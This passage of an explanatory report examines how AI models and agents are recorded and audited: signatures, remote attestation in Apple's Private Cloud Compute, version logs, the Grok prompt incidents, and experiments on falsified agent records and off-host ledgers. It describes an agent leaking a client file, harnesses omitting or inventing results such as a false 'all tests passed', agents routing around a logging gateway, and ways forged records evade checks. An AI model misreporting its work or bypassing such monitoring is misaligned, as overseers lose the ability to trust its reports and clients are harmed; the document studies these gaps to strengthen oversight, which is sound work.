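Tan and colleagues propose a gate that checks such statements before an organisation uses a model. The gate allows, blocks or quarantines the model and records why. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a file format that allows hidden code to run when the model loads. The gate scans the files, quarantines them and lists what is missing, such as a signature or a safer format. If the organisation then loads the model in an isolated environment and the model's code tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block it.

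The proposal is a four-page position paper with a plan for tests but no results yet. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that many models come without trustworthy records. They also say their scans can't reliably detect a backdoor (harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a rare trigger), so a backdoored model can still have a valid signature.

### Hosted models

A client who uses a model over the internet never receives its files, so the client can't hash them. The provider could publish one signed version and answer requests with a different one. Sharif writes in a draft proposal for an internet standard that no production system signs each answer in a way that binds it to a specific model version.

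Remote attestation gives users some evidence of what a distant server is running. In combination with a public log, it works like this:

1. As the server starts, its hardware hashes each piece of software before running it. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
2. A key inside the hardware signs the measurements.
3. The user's device checks that signature and looks for the same measurements in a public log of software releases.
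4. If it finds them, it encrypts the request so that only that server can read it.

Without the log, the provider could run a special version for one targeted user, and the attestation would correctly report a hash that nobody else had ever seen. The user's device therefore refuses a server unless the provider has listed its version in the public log.

The measurements cover only what the hardware hashed. The measured program may later load a new system prompt (the standing instructions the operator gives a model before the user's message) or weights from a separate store. Unless the hardware measures those too, the operator can change them and the attestation will look the same.

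### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses this method in its system for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. In *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the system in 2024, Apple promised to log measurements of all the code that runs on its servers. An iPhone sends data only to servers whose measurements match a logged release. Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if related updates come out. A phone may therefore send data to a server running software that no outsider has examined yet, but Apple can't remove the log entry without detection.

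In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the system to Google's data centres (Shaik, 2026, *Apple Just Made the Case for Confidential AI*). Because Apple doesn't build those machines, it keeps a second append-only record of all the hardware in the fleet. For components that could leak user data, the attestation also relies on at least two independent vendors, so a flaw in one vendor's security chip shouldn't be enough to fake the attestation. Apple said in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview.

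| Item | On Apple's servers | On Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and programs | Measurements in a public log, software published later | Apple promises to publish all software |
| Hardware | A certificate for each server | Append-only record of every machine |
| Weights | Protected from alteration on the server, but not among the items Apple lists for the log | Not mentioned |
| System prompts | Not among the items Apple lists for the log | Not mentioned |
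| Users' requests and the answers | Deleted after each response | Same policy |

Outsiders can therefore learn much more about the software around the model than about the model itself. When Apple announced the system, Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) reported the cryptographer Matthew Green's doubt about how much of the machine-learning code Apple would release. Apple has since let researchers run its releases on their own Macs, but with demonstration models, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Apple's current security guide has a chapter on settings and "cloud-distributed assets" that manage a server's behaviour between restarts, according to ConductAtlas's copy of the contents list, so some behaviour can presumably change without a new software release.

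These gaps matter less for Apple's stated purpose, which is to show that its servers don't keep or leak personal data. But a user who suspected that Apple had changed the model on a particular day couldn't use the items Apple lists to check. No one could recover a disputed answer from the servers either, because they are designed to delete it.

A provider that wanted users to detect such changes could have the hardware hash the weights and the system prompt, then log both hashes. The weights would stay secret, and so would a short system prompt if the provider added a random number to it before hashing.

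### A version history with a rollback

To show why one release replaced another, each log entry has to identify the previous entry, the reason for the change and the person who authorised it. Suppose the law firm kept this history of the model behind its agent. Each entry also has a hash of the system prompt, which doesn't change in this example.

| Entry | Model in use | Root hash | Previous entry | Reason | Authorised by | Entry's hash |
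|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2 February) | Base model | a1f0 | 0000 | First use | R. Osei | 27bd |
| 2 (20 February) | Fine-tune | 6c3e | 27bd | Better summaries | R. Osei | e915 |
| 3 (9 March) | Safety correction | b842 | e915 | Stop the agent emailing client files to outsiders | M. Lindqvist | 40d7 |
| 4 (12 March) | Fine-tune, restored | 6c3e | 40d7 | Correction also blocked emails to clients | M. Lindqvist | f26a |

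The agent allegedly emailed the file to the newspaper on 6 March, when entry 2 was in force. Three days later the firm retrained the model to prevent such emails. The correction blocked too much, so the firm went back to the earlier model. This rollback added entry 4 and removed nothing. Entry 4 has the same root hash as entry 2, which shows that the firm restored exactly the 6 March model. Its entry hash is new because it follows entry 3 and has its own date and reason.

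The client would want to know that the firm had fixed the problem and then undone the fix. The firm could try to hide this by deleting entries 3 and 4. The shortened log would still be a valid chain, and its last entry would match the model now running. The client would therefore need an outsider's copy of the signed head from 9 March or 12 March to expose the deletion.

If the firm's software fills in the "authorised by" column, the name there is only an assertion. If Lindqvist signs the entry with a key that only she controls, the log shows that her key was used to approve that exact change. CoSAI suggests chaining signatures, so that the record of a fine-tuned model refers back to the signed record of its base model. If the publisher never signed the base model, the chain can start only with the copy the firm downloaded.

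The history records which model the firm approved, but the firm might run a different one. To prevent this, the server could refuse to load any model or prompt that lacks an inclusion proof, and remote attestation could show outsiders that the server enforces this rule.

### The Grok prompt changes

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to explain several unannounced changes to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. In February, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone and that the company removed it once people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025).

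On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. It restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub and add checks to stop employees changing a prompt without review. The person responsible had bypassed the existing review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI did not disclose who the person was (Neowin, 2025) or explain how they had such access (heise online, *Manipulation of the system prompt*).

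The public had to rely on xAI's account of what changed and when. If outsiders had held signed heads of a version history, xAI could have revealed the prompt's text and let anyone check it against the logged hash. The log entries would also have shown how long the changed prompt was in use and whether the prompt xAI restored was identical to the one used before the change.

The history might not have identified the person responsible. Someone who can bypass a review might also be able to bypass the log, unless the server rejects unlogged prompts. Even then, the log would show only whose key approved the change, and the key could have been stolen. It wouldn't show whether a manager had asked for the change, which mattered because many people suspected that Grok was following Musk's politics.

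The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) also reports a change in Grok's answers that a record of prompts alone would not have explained. In tests in April, Grok's answers no longer included its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suggested that xAI might have fine-tuned the model or adjusted its output in some other way. If each log entry had included a hash of the weights, an auditor could have confirmed or ruled out fine-tuning. If neither the weights nor the prompt had changed, the auditor could have examined filters, search results or ordinary variation between answers.

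Disputes continued after xAI published Grok's prompts. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed an update to other code in the system, made on 7 July at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. KEYT reported that the update was active for 16 hours. xAI said the instructions at fault included one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. But Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text doesn't appear in xAI's published history of prompts. xAI updated that history by hand, and Willison urged the company to automate the updates so that they happened whenever a new prompt went into use.

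GitHub stores files with Git, which links each version to the previous one by hash, so anyone with an earlier copy could have detected a rewritten history. xAI's published record was incomplete because it contained only the files that staff had chosen to copy there, and Grok also received instructions from elsewhere. To catch the July change, the software would have had to hash the full set of standing instructions when it passed them to the model.

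## Who should write the record of an agent's actions?

A version history can show which model and prompt the law firm's agent was using on 6 March, but not whether the agent sent the email. The client needs a record of the action itself to find that out. In most systems only the harness writes this record, although several other programs handle the same action and could each keep their own.

### Following one email

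Suppose the agent did send the file to the newspaper. In a system with all the usual parts, the email would go through these steps:

1. The harness sends the user's instructions and the contents of the folder to the model. The model's reply contains a tool call: email this file to this address.
2. The harness asks an authorisation server whether the agent may send email for this user. The server approves and issues a short-lived permit.
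3. The harness passes the call and the permit to a tool gateway, a server that relays agents' calls to outside tools.
4. The mail server delivers the email.
5. The result goes back through the gateway to the harness, which includes it in its next request to the model.

Each program handles only part of the action, which limits what it can record.

| Who writes the record | What it can contain | What it misses |
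|---|---|---|
| Model provider, or a proxy in front of the model | The full request and the model's reply, including the proposed email | Whether the harness carried out the call, and whether the result it reported was true |
| Harness | Every step it handled, including any approval by a person | Anything it drops or misreports, and actions taken outside it |
| Authorisation server | Who asked for permission, for which tool, and the answer | Whether the agent used the permission, and often what the email contained |
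| Tool gateway | The exact arguments and result of each call it relays | Calls sent by another route, and the reason for the call |
| Mail server | The recipient, the time and a hash of each attachment | Which model and prompt led to the email, and whether a person was using the account |

The harness handles the most steps, but it is also the program being audited. The mail server has the best evidence of whether the file left the firm, and the model provider has the best evidence of whether the model proposed sending it. If the mail server recorded a delivery but the provider has no record of a model reply proposing it, an auditor should look for a person or another program that used the same account.

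A gateway's record is complete only if all of the agent's tool calls go through the gateway. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports tests with two agent programs in which the built-in shell, file and web tools were left on alongside a gateway. The model used those tools to perform the sensitive action, so the gateway never received the call.

Even software designed to capture everything an agent does can leave gaps. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system records what passes between the agent's program and the outside world, such as model calls, tool calls and approvals. In ten test scenarios, it captured every expected model call and every call made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools. But it captured only about 65% of the kinds of evidence the scenarios called for, because it doesn't yet record some types of event.

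### What an entry should contain

The auditor may read an entry months after the event, when the software has changed and staff have forgotten the details. This table shows the fields that would be most useful, with invented values for the email.

| Field | Example | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Agent 2.1, model 6c3e, prompt 91bd | Which software proposed the email |
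| User | J. Marsh's account | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Tool | Email tool, version 1.4 | Which program carried out the action |
| Exact arguments | Recipient, subject, text and a hash of each attachment | What the agent sent, and to whom |
| Permission | Allowed by rule 12 at 14:07:02 | Whether a check came before the email, and which one |
| Result | Accepted by the mail server | Whether the action succeeded |
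| Time | 6 March, 14:07:03 | When it happened |
| Correlation identifier | 7f3a | Which entries in other logs concern the same email |

The harness creates the correlation identifier and passes it to every program that handles the action. Without it, an auditor has to match entries by time and recipient, which is unreliable if the programs' clocks are out of sync or the agent sent several emails to one address in the same minute.

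The permission also has to refer to the exact arguments. If the entry records only that a partner approved "send email", the partner may have approved a message to the client without knowing about one to the newspaper. The log could hold a hash of the arguments the partner approved, so that a reviewer can check it against the arguments the tool received.

### The IETF drafts

Developers have no agreed format for such entries. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. Each entry includes the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome, the time and a hash of the previous entry. A revision in August added a field recording whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action.

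This addition is useful because an entry written afterwards can't show that a permission check came first. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft says that an entry must be written before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message, and that another should follow with the result. If the agent crashes in between, the first entry still shows that an email may have gone out. But the software fills in the field itself, so it could mislabel a late entry. An auditor could rule this out if a time-stamping authority had stamped the entry before the mail server delivered the email.

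Some important details are optional or missing in Sharif's draft. The model's version is optional, and there is no dedicated field for the user who asked for the action. The draft also forbids raw inputs and outputs, so a tool call's entry holds a single hash of all the arguments. The newspaper's copy of the file wouldn't be enough to reproduce that hash, which also covers the recipient, subject and text. The mail gateway in Zhao's case avoids this problem by hashing each attachment separately. Under Sharif's draft, a firm that wants to keep the arguments has to store them in another system. If it later deletes them, an auditor can use the hash to confirm a correct guess about the whole message, but can't read the recipient from it.

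The draft allows an agent to write its own log at the two lowest of five trust levels, where no outside authority has vouched for the agent's identity. For the other three, it recommends an independent writer, such as a gateway, on the grounds that an independent writer has no incentive to omit or alter entries. That claim is doubtful if the law firm runs the gateway, because the firm would lose the same lawsuit whichever of its programs wrote the entry.

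Sharif's draft, unlike the SCITT standard, is still a working document. IETF drafts expire after six months, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as work in progress. Its tracker listed the March version as an individual submission, meaning no working group had adopted it. Drafts called AIVS, Agent Action Receipts and AIMS partly overlap with it, so a developer who picks a format now may have to convert the logs later.

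### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

The auditor may have nothing except the harness's own record. Dai and colleagues found no independently checkable record in the sixteen agent frameworks they audited, and they also tested whether careful reading could make up for its absence. They ran five coding harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, eight based on production failures and six on reported bugs in open-source software. Three AI models then read the records. With each record, they also received the failing test's output from before the run and the final changes to the code, neither of which the harness had written.

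The models identified what had been wrong with the code in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, and in 17% or fewer when they had only the final code. But they judged their own evidence poorly. Each model quoted passages to support its answers and labelled the ones that rested on more than the agent's own words. All three overestimated the share of such passages, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Between 4% and 15% of the quoted passages did not appear in the material.

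Dai and colleagues then took 115 records and removed, changed or added one item in a copy of each. The readers saw the original and the altered copy in separate sessions. Three volunteers also read each copy, and the majority decided the human verdict.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
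| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but an auditor could hardly rely on it. If 5 records in 100 were altered, Gemini would flag about 4 of them and about 40 of the 95 unaltered ones, so roughly nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. Claude would flag 2 or 3 of the altered records and about 5 of the unaltered ones.

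Dai and colleagues refined the alterations until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. A model from another vendor did slightly better, choosing correctly 61% of the time. Clumsier forgeries would presumably be easier to spot, and newer models may notice more. The human volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, so their results may not apply to professional auditors.

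Missing content was especially hard to detect. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models, Claude and DeepSeek, whether the 28 falsified records that had passed the hash-chain check were faithful. Half of these records lacked a reply, and the other half contained an invented sentence in which the agent claimed that it had rerun all the tests and they had passed. Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records that lacked a reply, but also 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14, but also 11 of 14 honest records. Claude rejected all 14 records with the invented claim, and DeepSeek rejected 11. But when Dai and colleagues asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented claim as the agent's own report every time.

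### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues' solution is to add a second writer, a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same events. It records them at two points that the harness can't avoid. A proxy between the harness and the model copies every request and reply. Software in the surrounding sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, logs each program that starts and each file that changes. In later tests, this software also logged exit codes, which are numbers that indicate whether a program succeeded or failed. The second writer links all these entries in a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest one.

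A program then compares this ledger with the harness's record in both directions. For the law firm, the result might look like this:

| Outside ledger | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the client's folder | Opened the client's folder | Match |
| Emailed the file to the newspaper | No entry | Omission |
| No entry | Client approved the summary | Fabrication |
| Emailed the summary to the insurer | Emailed the summary to the client | Rewrite |

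The comparison has to allow for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message. For each record format, Dai and colleagues wrote a short rule for splitting the record into comparable items and, where necessary, a list of exemptions. The exemptions depend on an item's place in the record, not its wording, so a dishonest harness can't get a false entry accepted by copying the wording of an exempt item.

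They tested the method on one record at a time, as an auditor would use it. The last column counts unaltered records in which the program reported something that the ledger lacked.

| Records tested | Alterations reported | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent's model | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 with later additions |
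| Three harnesses, with GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses, with GPT-5.5 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm figures for the DeepSeek runs are hard to interpret because Dai and colleagues added exemptions after reading some of the records. The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before any of those records existed. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, they also compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a run on a different task, and the program flagged all 199.

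The opposite comparison, which looks for ledger entries missing from the record, also reported gaps in 15 of the 84 unaltered records. These gaps were real. The unmodified SWE-agent had dropped 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%), which left gaps in 19 of its 28 records. In 21 cases the model had sent several calls at once, in 14 it had included a setting that SWE-agent rejects, and 2 cases remain unexplained. At the thresholds set beforehand, the comparison also missed the gaps in 4 of those 19 records.

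An AI reader may gain little from the ledger without this mechanical comparison. When Dai and colleagues gave the readers both records, the readers' success at naming the fault changed by at most two points on the first set of runs. The researchers didn't test whether readers with the ledger could find alterations.

In a harder test, Dai and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to slip one false item into each of 100 records. The program caught all 65 attempts that used new text. It missed the other 35, which repeated a genuine passage from the same run, because it checked only that the text appeared somewhere in the ledger. The law firm's harness could do the same, for instance by repeating a client's real approval of one email next to a different email. A stricter version of the program lets each item in the ledger match only once, with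 an exception for tool outputs that a harness stores twice. It caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

### Bypass and collusion

The second writer is useful only if the harness can't bypass it. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues cut off every network route except the one to the proxy, and no connection by any other route succeeded. This is fairly easy to set up for an agent that repairs code on one machine. The law firm's agent has to send email, so the firm would need to direct all its email through a gateway that keeps a log, and block other routes such as a webmail page the agent could open in a browser.

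A harness can also mislead both the model and the second writer. If it reports to the model that a failed test passed, the false result enters the ledger as part of the next request and agrees with the record. Dai and colleagues built such a harness and ran it 14 times. It had a failed test to disguise in 11 of those runs, and the exit codes exposed the false result every time, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs. But an exit code shows only success or failure, so it would stay the same if the harness changed a name in a document before passing it to the model.

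A copy of the model's traffic doesn't include the last tool output of a run, because the harness never sends that output back to the model. Of the 66 alterations, the program missed two, and one of those had changed "failed" to "passed" in the final output. If the agent's last act is to send an email, the mail server's own log is therefore better evidence of delivery than a copy of the model's traffic.

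Dai and colleagues distrust the harness but assume that the operator is honest, which is a more serious problem for the law firm's client. If the firm controls both the harness and the outside ledger, it can write the same false account in each, and the comparison will show no discrepancy.

The client therefore needs at least one record that the firm doesn't control. The model provider may have one. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and each matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they tested later, the provider returned only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316. They fetched the 708 copies within 24 hours, whereas a client may not learn of a leak for months. The provider's copies also stop at the model's reply, so they can't show whether the email went out.

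Collusion is harder when more parties have to take part. To hide the email, the firm would need the model provider and the company that runs its mail server to cooperate, and even then the newspaper's mail provider would have a record of the message arriving.

All these tests used programming tasks that took at most seven minutes, in a sandbox run by one team. They are strong evidence that comparing two records works better than rereading one, but weaker evidence that this holds for agents that work for days, share tools with other agents or act mainly through outside services.

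### Records lost under load

Honest software can also lose entries when several agents write to the same log at once. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a program that checks an agent's actions before running them and logs each stage in a shared file. When the test cases ran one after another, the log was complete. When several writers added entries at the same time, it silently lost some:

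| Simultaneous writers | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The file also contained 12 damaged lines. Jing found that the program skipped such lines without warning when reading the log, so operators need a separate check that counts them.

A hash chain may not reveal that one entry has overwritten another. Suppose two agents each finish an action at the same moment. Both writers read the latest hash, 61d8, and each prepares an entry that follows it. If one entry then overwrites the other, the remaining entry still links correctly to 61d8, and later entries link to it. The chain verifies, although the record of one action is gone. Anyone who treats a missing entry as evidence that an agent did nothing should first rule out an overwrite.

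Jing fixed the fault by making each writer lock the file, add its entry in a single write and wait until the disk had stored it. The log then lost no entries in five repetitions with each number of writers tested, up to eight, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. These figures come from one program on one Windows computer, so other systems will lose different amounts. An operator can easily repeat the test by having several agents perform a known number of actions and counting the entries.

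Sending entries to a central server avoids conflicts over writing to a file, but the server can become a bottleneck. In an experiment with 314 machines in ten regions, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system lost no records, but it accepted no more than 61.6 requests per second as the load varied ninefold, and the slowest 1% of requests took 26.8 seconds or more.

Such a delay would hold up the agent if the harness waits for the server to store each entry before acting. But a harness that doesn't wait may send an email and then crash before the server has stored the entry. Waiting makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a confidential file, while the server can store the entry for a routine search later. It would also help if the harness numbered the actions before sending them to the log, because a lost entry would leave a gap in the numbers.

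### What off-host recording costs

Off-host recording means keeping the second record on a machine that the agent can't control. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the proxy added a median of only about 1.2 milliseconds to a model call, which often takes seconds. The ledger needed in principle only 1.08 times as much space as the harness's records, but it took up 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the second writer kept each version.

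For a law firm, the largest drawback is likely to be the risk to client privacy. The requests to the model contain the client's documents, so a ledger of those requests is a second copy of the documents. Storing it with an outside company creates another place where thieves or curious employees could read them. If the client later has a right to have the documents erased, the firm has to deal with that copy as well.

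Storing only hashes reduces this exposure but makes the comparison less reliable. Dai and colleagues compared text, so their program could allow for changes in spacing or a shortened passage. One of the harnesses, cline, cut some long tool outputs to 8,000 characters before sending them to the model but kept the full version in its record. A program can recognise this if it has both texts, but with only their hashes it couldn't tell a shortened document from a forged one, because the hashes would differ in either case.

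Encryption is a better compromise, depending on who holds the key. Kodathala's gateway encrypts messages, tool arguments and results before storing them, but it also keeps the key, so anyone who takes control of the gateway can read them. A gateway has to handle the plain text briefly to relay an email, but it could then encrypt its own copy with an independent auditor's public key, so that only the auditor could decrypt it. Anyone who later stole the entries couldn't read them, although someone who controlled the gateway could still copy new emails as they passed through.

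The law firm doesn't need to store everything twice. Its mail server, run by an outside company, could record the recipient, time, correlation identifier and attachment hashes of every external email, while the harness keeps the full text inside the firm. The mail company already handles this information, so the client loses little privacy, and an auditor could still discover an email that the harness left out. The auditor would need the harness's record, or the model provider's copy if the provider kept one, to find out why the agent sent it.

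## What can a log settle in a dispute, and what can it not?

Even when several programs have recorded the same email, the firm and its client may disagree about what the records need to show. If the firm has told clients that "a person approves every external email", the client may say that a click in a chat window isn't approval, or that nobody can properly approve ten emails at once. The two sides need to settle such points before anyone opens the logs, because afterwards each will prefer the answer that helps its own case.

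### From a statement to a claim

According to Zhao, an auditor can check a claim about an agent only if it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain those records. The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these things, so no log can confirm or refute it. Zhao adapted the requirement from ISAE 3000, an international standard under which accountants check whether suitable criteria and enough evidence exist before they accept assurance work.

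Zhao applies the method to a firm much like the law firm. The records are invented for teaching, and nobody ran an agent. The firm's policy, P-7, requires a grant to cover each external email with an attachment. A grant is a permission that the authorisation server issues and logs. It must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. The firm's statement then becomes a claim that an auditor can check: throughout March, the agent complied with version 3 of P-7 whenever it emailed an attachment to someone outside the firm.

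This claim is narrower than the original statement. It leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. A client who relied on the original wording might object to both changes, but can now see exactly what the firm is claiming.

The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries. The auditor compares these three records and reaches one of three verdicts on the claim. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one email broke the policy. It is supported if they show that the auditor has seen every email in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the record that would have settled it.

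### Five states of evidence

Zhao takes the case through five states, A to E, which differ in the records the auditor has.

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets it email any address | March claim undecidable |
| B | For email 19, all three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment's hash, and the user Alvarez approved the grant first | Email 19 complied |
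| C | Email 23 went to a press address. The agent's log has a confirmation from its own chat window, but the grant log has no matching grant | Email 23 broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | For email 31, the agent's log names no grant, and the server lost its log for that hour in a storage migration | Email 31 undecidable |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four, and the fourth has no grant | Fourth email undecidable |

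In state C, the confirmation doesn't count because the agent's own interface wrote it, and P-7 requires a grant from the server. The verdict means only that the email broke P-7; Alvarez may well have wanted to send it.

Email 23 and the fourth email in state E both lack a grant, but only email 23 contradicts the claim, because the agent's own log shows that the agent sent it. The fourth email came from an account that people could also use, so nobody has established that the agent sent it. If the gateway had recorded which program was connected, the auditor could have determined whether it did.

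Email 23 contradicts the claim only if the grant log is complete for the whole period in which somebody could have approved it. If the server's lost hour fell within that period, the missing entries might include the grant, and email 23 would be undecidable too. The auditor therefore has to know how long a grant stays valid before treating a missing grant as proof of a violation.

### One exception is enough

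A claim about every email is much easier to contradict than to support. Suppose the gateway's log shows that the agent sent 40 emails with attachments in March. This table shows how the verdict depends on the other evidence.

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 39 emails match a grant, and a complete grant log has none for the other | Contradicted |
| 39 emails match a grant, and the server lost the entries that might cover the other | Undecidable |
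| All 40 match, but the agent could also have sent email through a webmail page | Undecidable |
| All 40 match, the gateway's log is complete, and the agent had no other way to send email | Supported |

To contradict the claim, the auditor needs the whole log of grants but only one email that violated the policy. Supporting it requires accounting for every email, including any the agent might have sent by another route.

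The wording of the claim also affects how much a lost record matters. If the firm had claimed that at least 95% of its emails met the policy, 38 compliant emails out of 40 would have been enough. The auditor could have supported that claim with one grant missing, as long as no other emails existed. Zhao leaves sampling and tolerable error aside, although professional auditors use both. A firm that can't promise that every email complies would do better to claim a percentage.

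### Why a valid log can't prove that it is complete

Zhao proves that no amount of checking the agent's own log can support the claim. The argument compares two possible histories of the same month:

1. In one history, the agent sends two emails, both with valid grants. The claim is true.
2. In the other, it sends the same two emails and a third without a grant, but leaves the third out of its log. The claim is false.
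3. The log contains the same two entries in both histories.
4. An auditor who has only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both.
5. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. An auditor who must never give a wrong verdict can only answer "undecidable".

Hashes, signatures and witnesses don't help distinguish the two histories, because the log and its signed head are the same in both. The falsified records in Dai and colleagues' experiments passed verification for a similar reason.

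The auditor can tell the two histories apart by checking the gateway's list of emails, which has two entries in one history and three in the other. The list can't show whether anyone approved the third email, so the auditor also needs the grant log.

The same argument applies to approvals. If only the agent's chat window records them, the auditor can't tell whether Alvarez confirmed every email in a given month or the software logged some confirmations by itself. The auditor can tell from the grant log, provided that it covers the exact recipient and attachment.

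The proof requires that an auditor never reach a wrong verdict, so the auditor has to take a far-fetched history as seriously as a likely one. In practice, people settle disputes with less certainty. If the agent could have avoided the gateway only by defeating several separate controls, a reasonable client might accept that it didn't do so. The proof shows that the agent's log can't establish the claim by itself, but it doesn't make the claim any less likely to be true.

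### Testing the assumptions

Zhao's results rest on a simplified model of who can falsify what. In this model, an independent writer, such as the gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, can't alter those records. It may leave actions out of its own log, but it never records an action it didn't take.

The assumption of accuracy matters most when the auditor relies on a record being absent. If the authorisation server had overwritten a grant, as Jing's test program did with some of its log entries, the auditor would wrongly report a violation in state C. Independence is also relative, since in Zhao's case other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the server. That may reassure the firm's managers but gives the client little protection.

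In the model, an approval recorded under a person's account also counts as that person's own. If a colleague used Alvarez's unlocked computer to approve a request, the log would contain a valid grant that Alvarez never approved.

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is less realistic. Suppose an employee emails the file to the newspaper from the shared account, then adds an entry to the agent's log to blame the agent. The gateway would list a real delivery, the agent's log would contain a matching entry, and the auditor would conclude that the agent broke the policy. To rule this out, the auditor needs a record of the sender that the firm's staff couldn't have written, such as the gateway's own log of which program was connected.

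Dropping these assumptions only adds possible histories, so it doesn't help the agent's log settle the dispute. If the auditor can't tell two histories apart with the assumptions, both remain possible without them. Verdicts of "supported" and "contradicted" may no longer hold, because one of the added histories could fit the log but conflict with the verdict.

Zhao has not tested how well auditors use the method. The proposed test would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some of the records, and measure how often auditors reach the right verdict and how long they take.

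### What perfect records leave open

Some of the questions that matter most to the client would remain open even if all three of Zhao's logs were complete and accurate and their writers were entirely trustworthy.

The logs couldn't show what Alvarez understood. In state B, the server logged the approval of email 19 at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later. The grant includes the recipient and the attachment's hash, but Alvarez may not have opened the attachment. If the server had also logged when it displayed the request, and Alvarez had approved a 60-page file two seconds later, the auditor could infer that nobody had read it. A longer delay would be little proof that Alvarez had read the file, since Alvarez might have been on the phone.

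Alvarez's intent is also uncertain. The confirmation of email 23 would look the same in the log whether Alvarez meant to leak the file, mistook the address for the outside counsel's, or clicked a button just to close the window. To find out which, an investigator would have to interview Alvarez or look for messages to the journalist.

A log can show the order of events without showing what caused them. Suppose an agent opened a document containing the sentence "send a copy to the press office" and then emailed the document to a newspaper. The sentence may have prompted the email, but so may the user's instructions or a fault in the address book. The firm could run the agent many times with and without the sentence. If the agent sent the document only when the sentence was present, that would be good evidence that the sentence caused the email, but the evidence would come from the experiment,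 not the log.

The logs also cannot show who is legally responsible. The firm, the software's developer and Alvarez may each have had duties under contracts or laws, and the logs contain only some of the facts relevant to those duties. Zhao therefore limits each verdict to whether the firm followed its stated policy.

Some policies are hard to check from structured records. An auditor can automatically check an email recipient's address against a grant. But if the policy forbids emails that disclose identifying information, someone has to read the text and judge whether, for example, "the mayor's younger brother" identifies a person.

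### Who bears the doubt when a record is missing?

In state D, the server lost the log that might have contained the grant for email 31. Zhao says reporting a violation would be an error, because the grant may have existed even though no record survives. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty and whether a missing record should ever count as a violation.

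One possible answer is an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing record would have counted against the party that should have kept it. The client has a good argument for this, because the firm chose the software, stored the log and could have sent copies elsewhere, while the client could do none of these things. If the firm faces no penalty for a lost log but would lose a client over a proven violation, it is better off losing the log.

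The firm can reply that records often disappear innocently. Most of the failures Ayer counted in certificate logs came from poor storage design and delays, not from deception. An adverse inference could also harm someone who didn't control the log. If the auditor assumes that nobody approved email 31, the firm may discipline an employee who did approve it. A firm that fears the inference may also keep every document indefinitely, which would create a new risk for its clients.

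How much a gap in the log should count against the firm depends on how often the system loses records by accident. Suppose the agent sends 100,000 emails, 1% of which break the policy, and staff delete the records of half of those violations. The system also loses some of the remaining records by accident.

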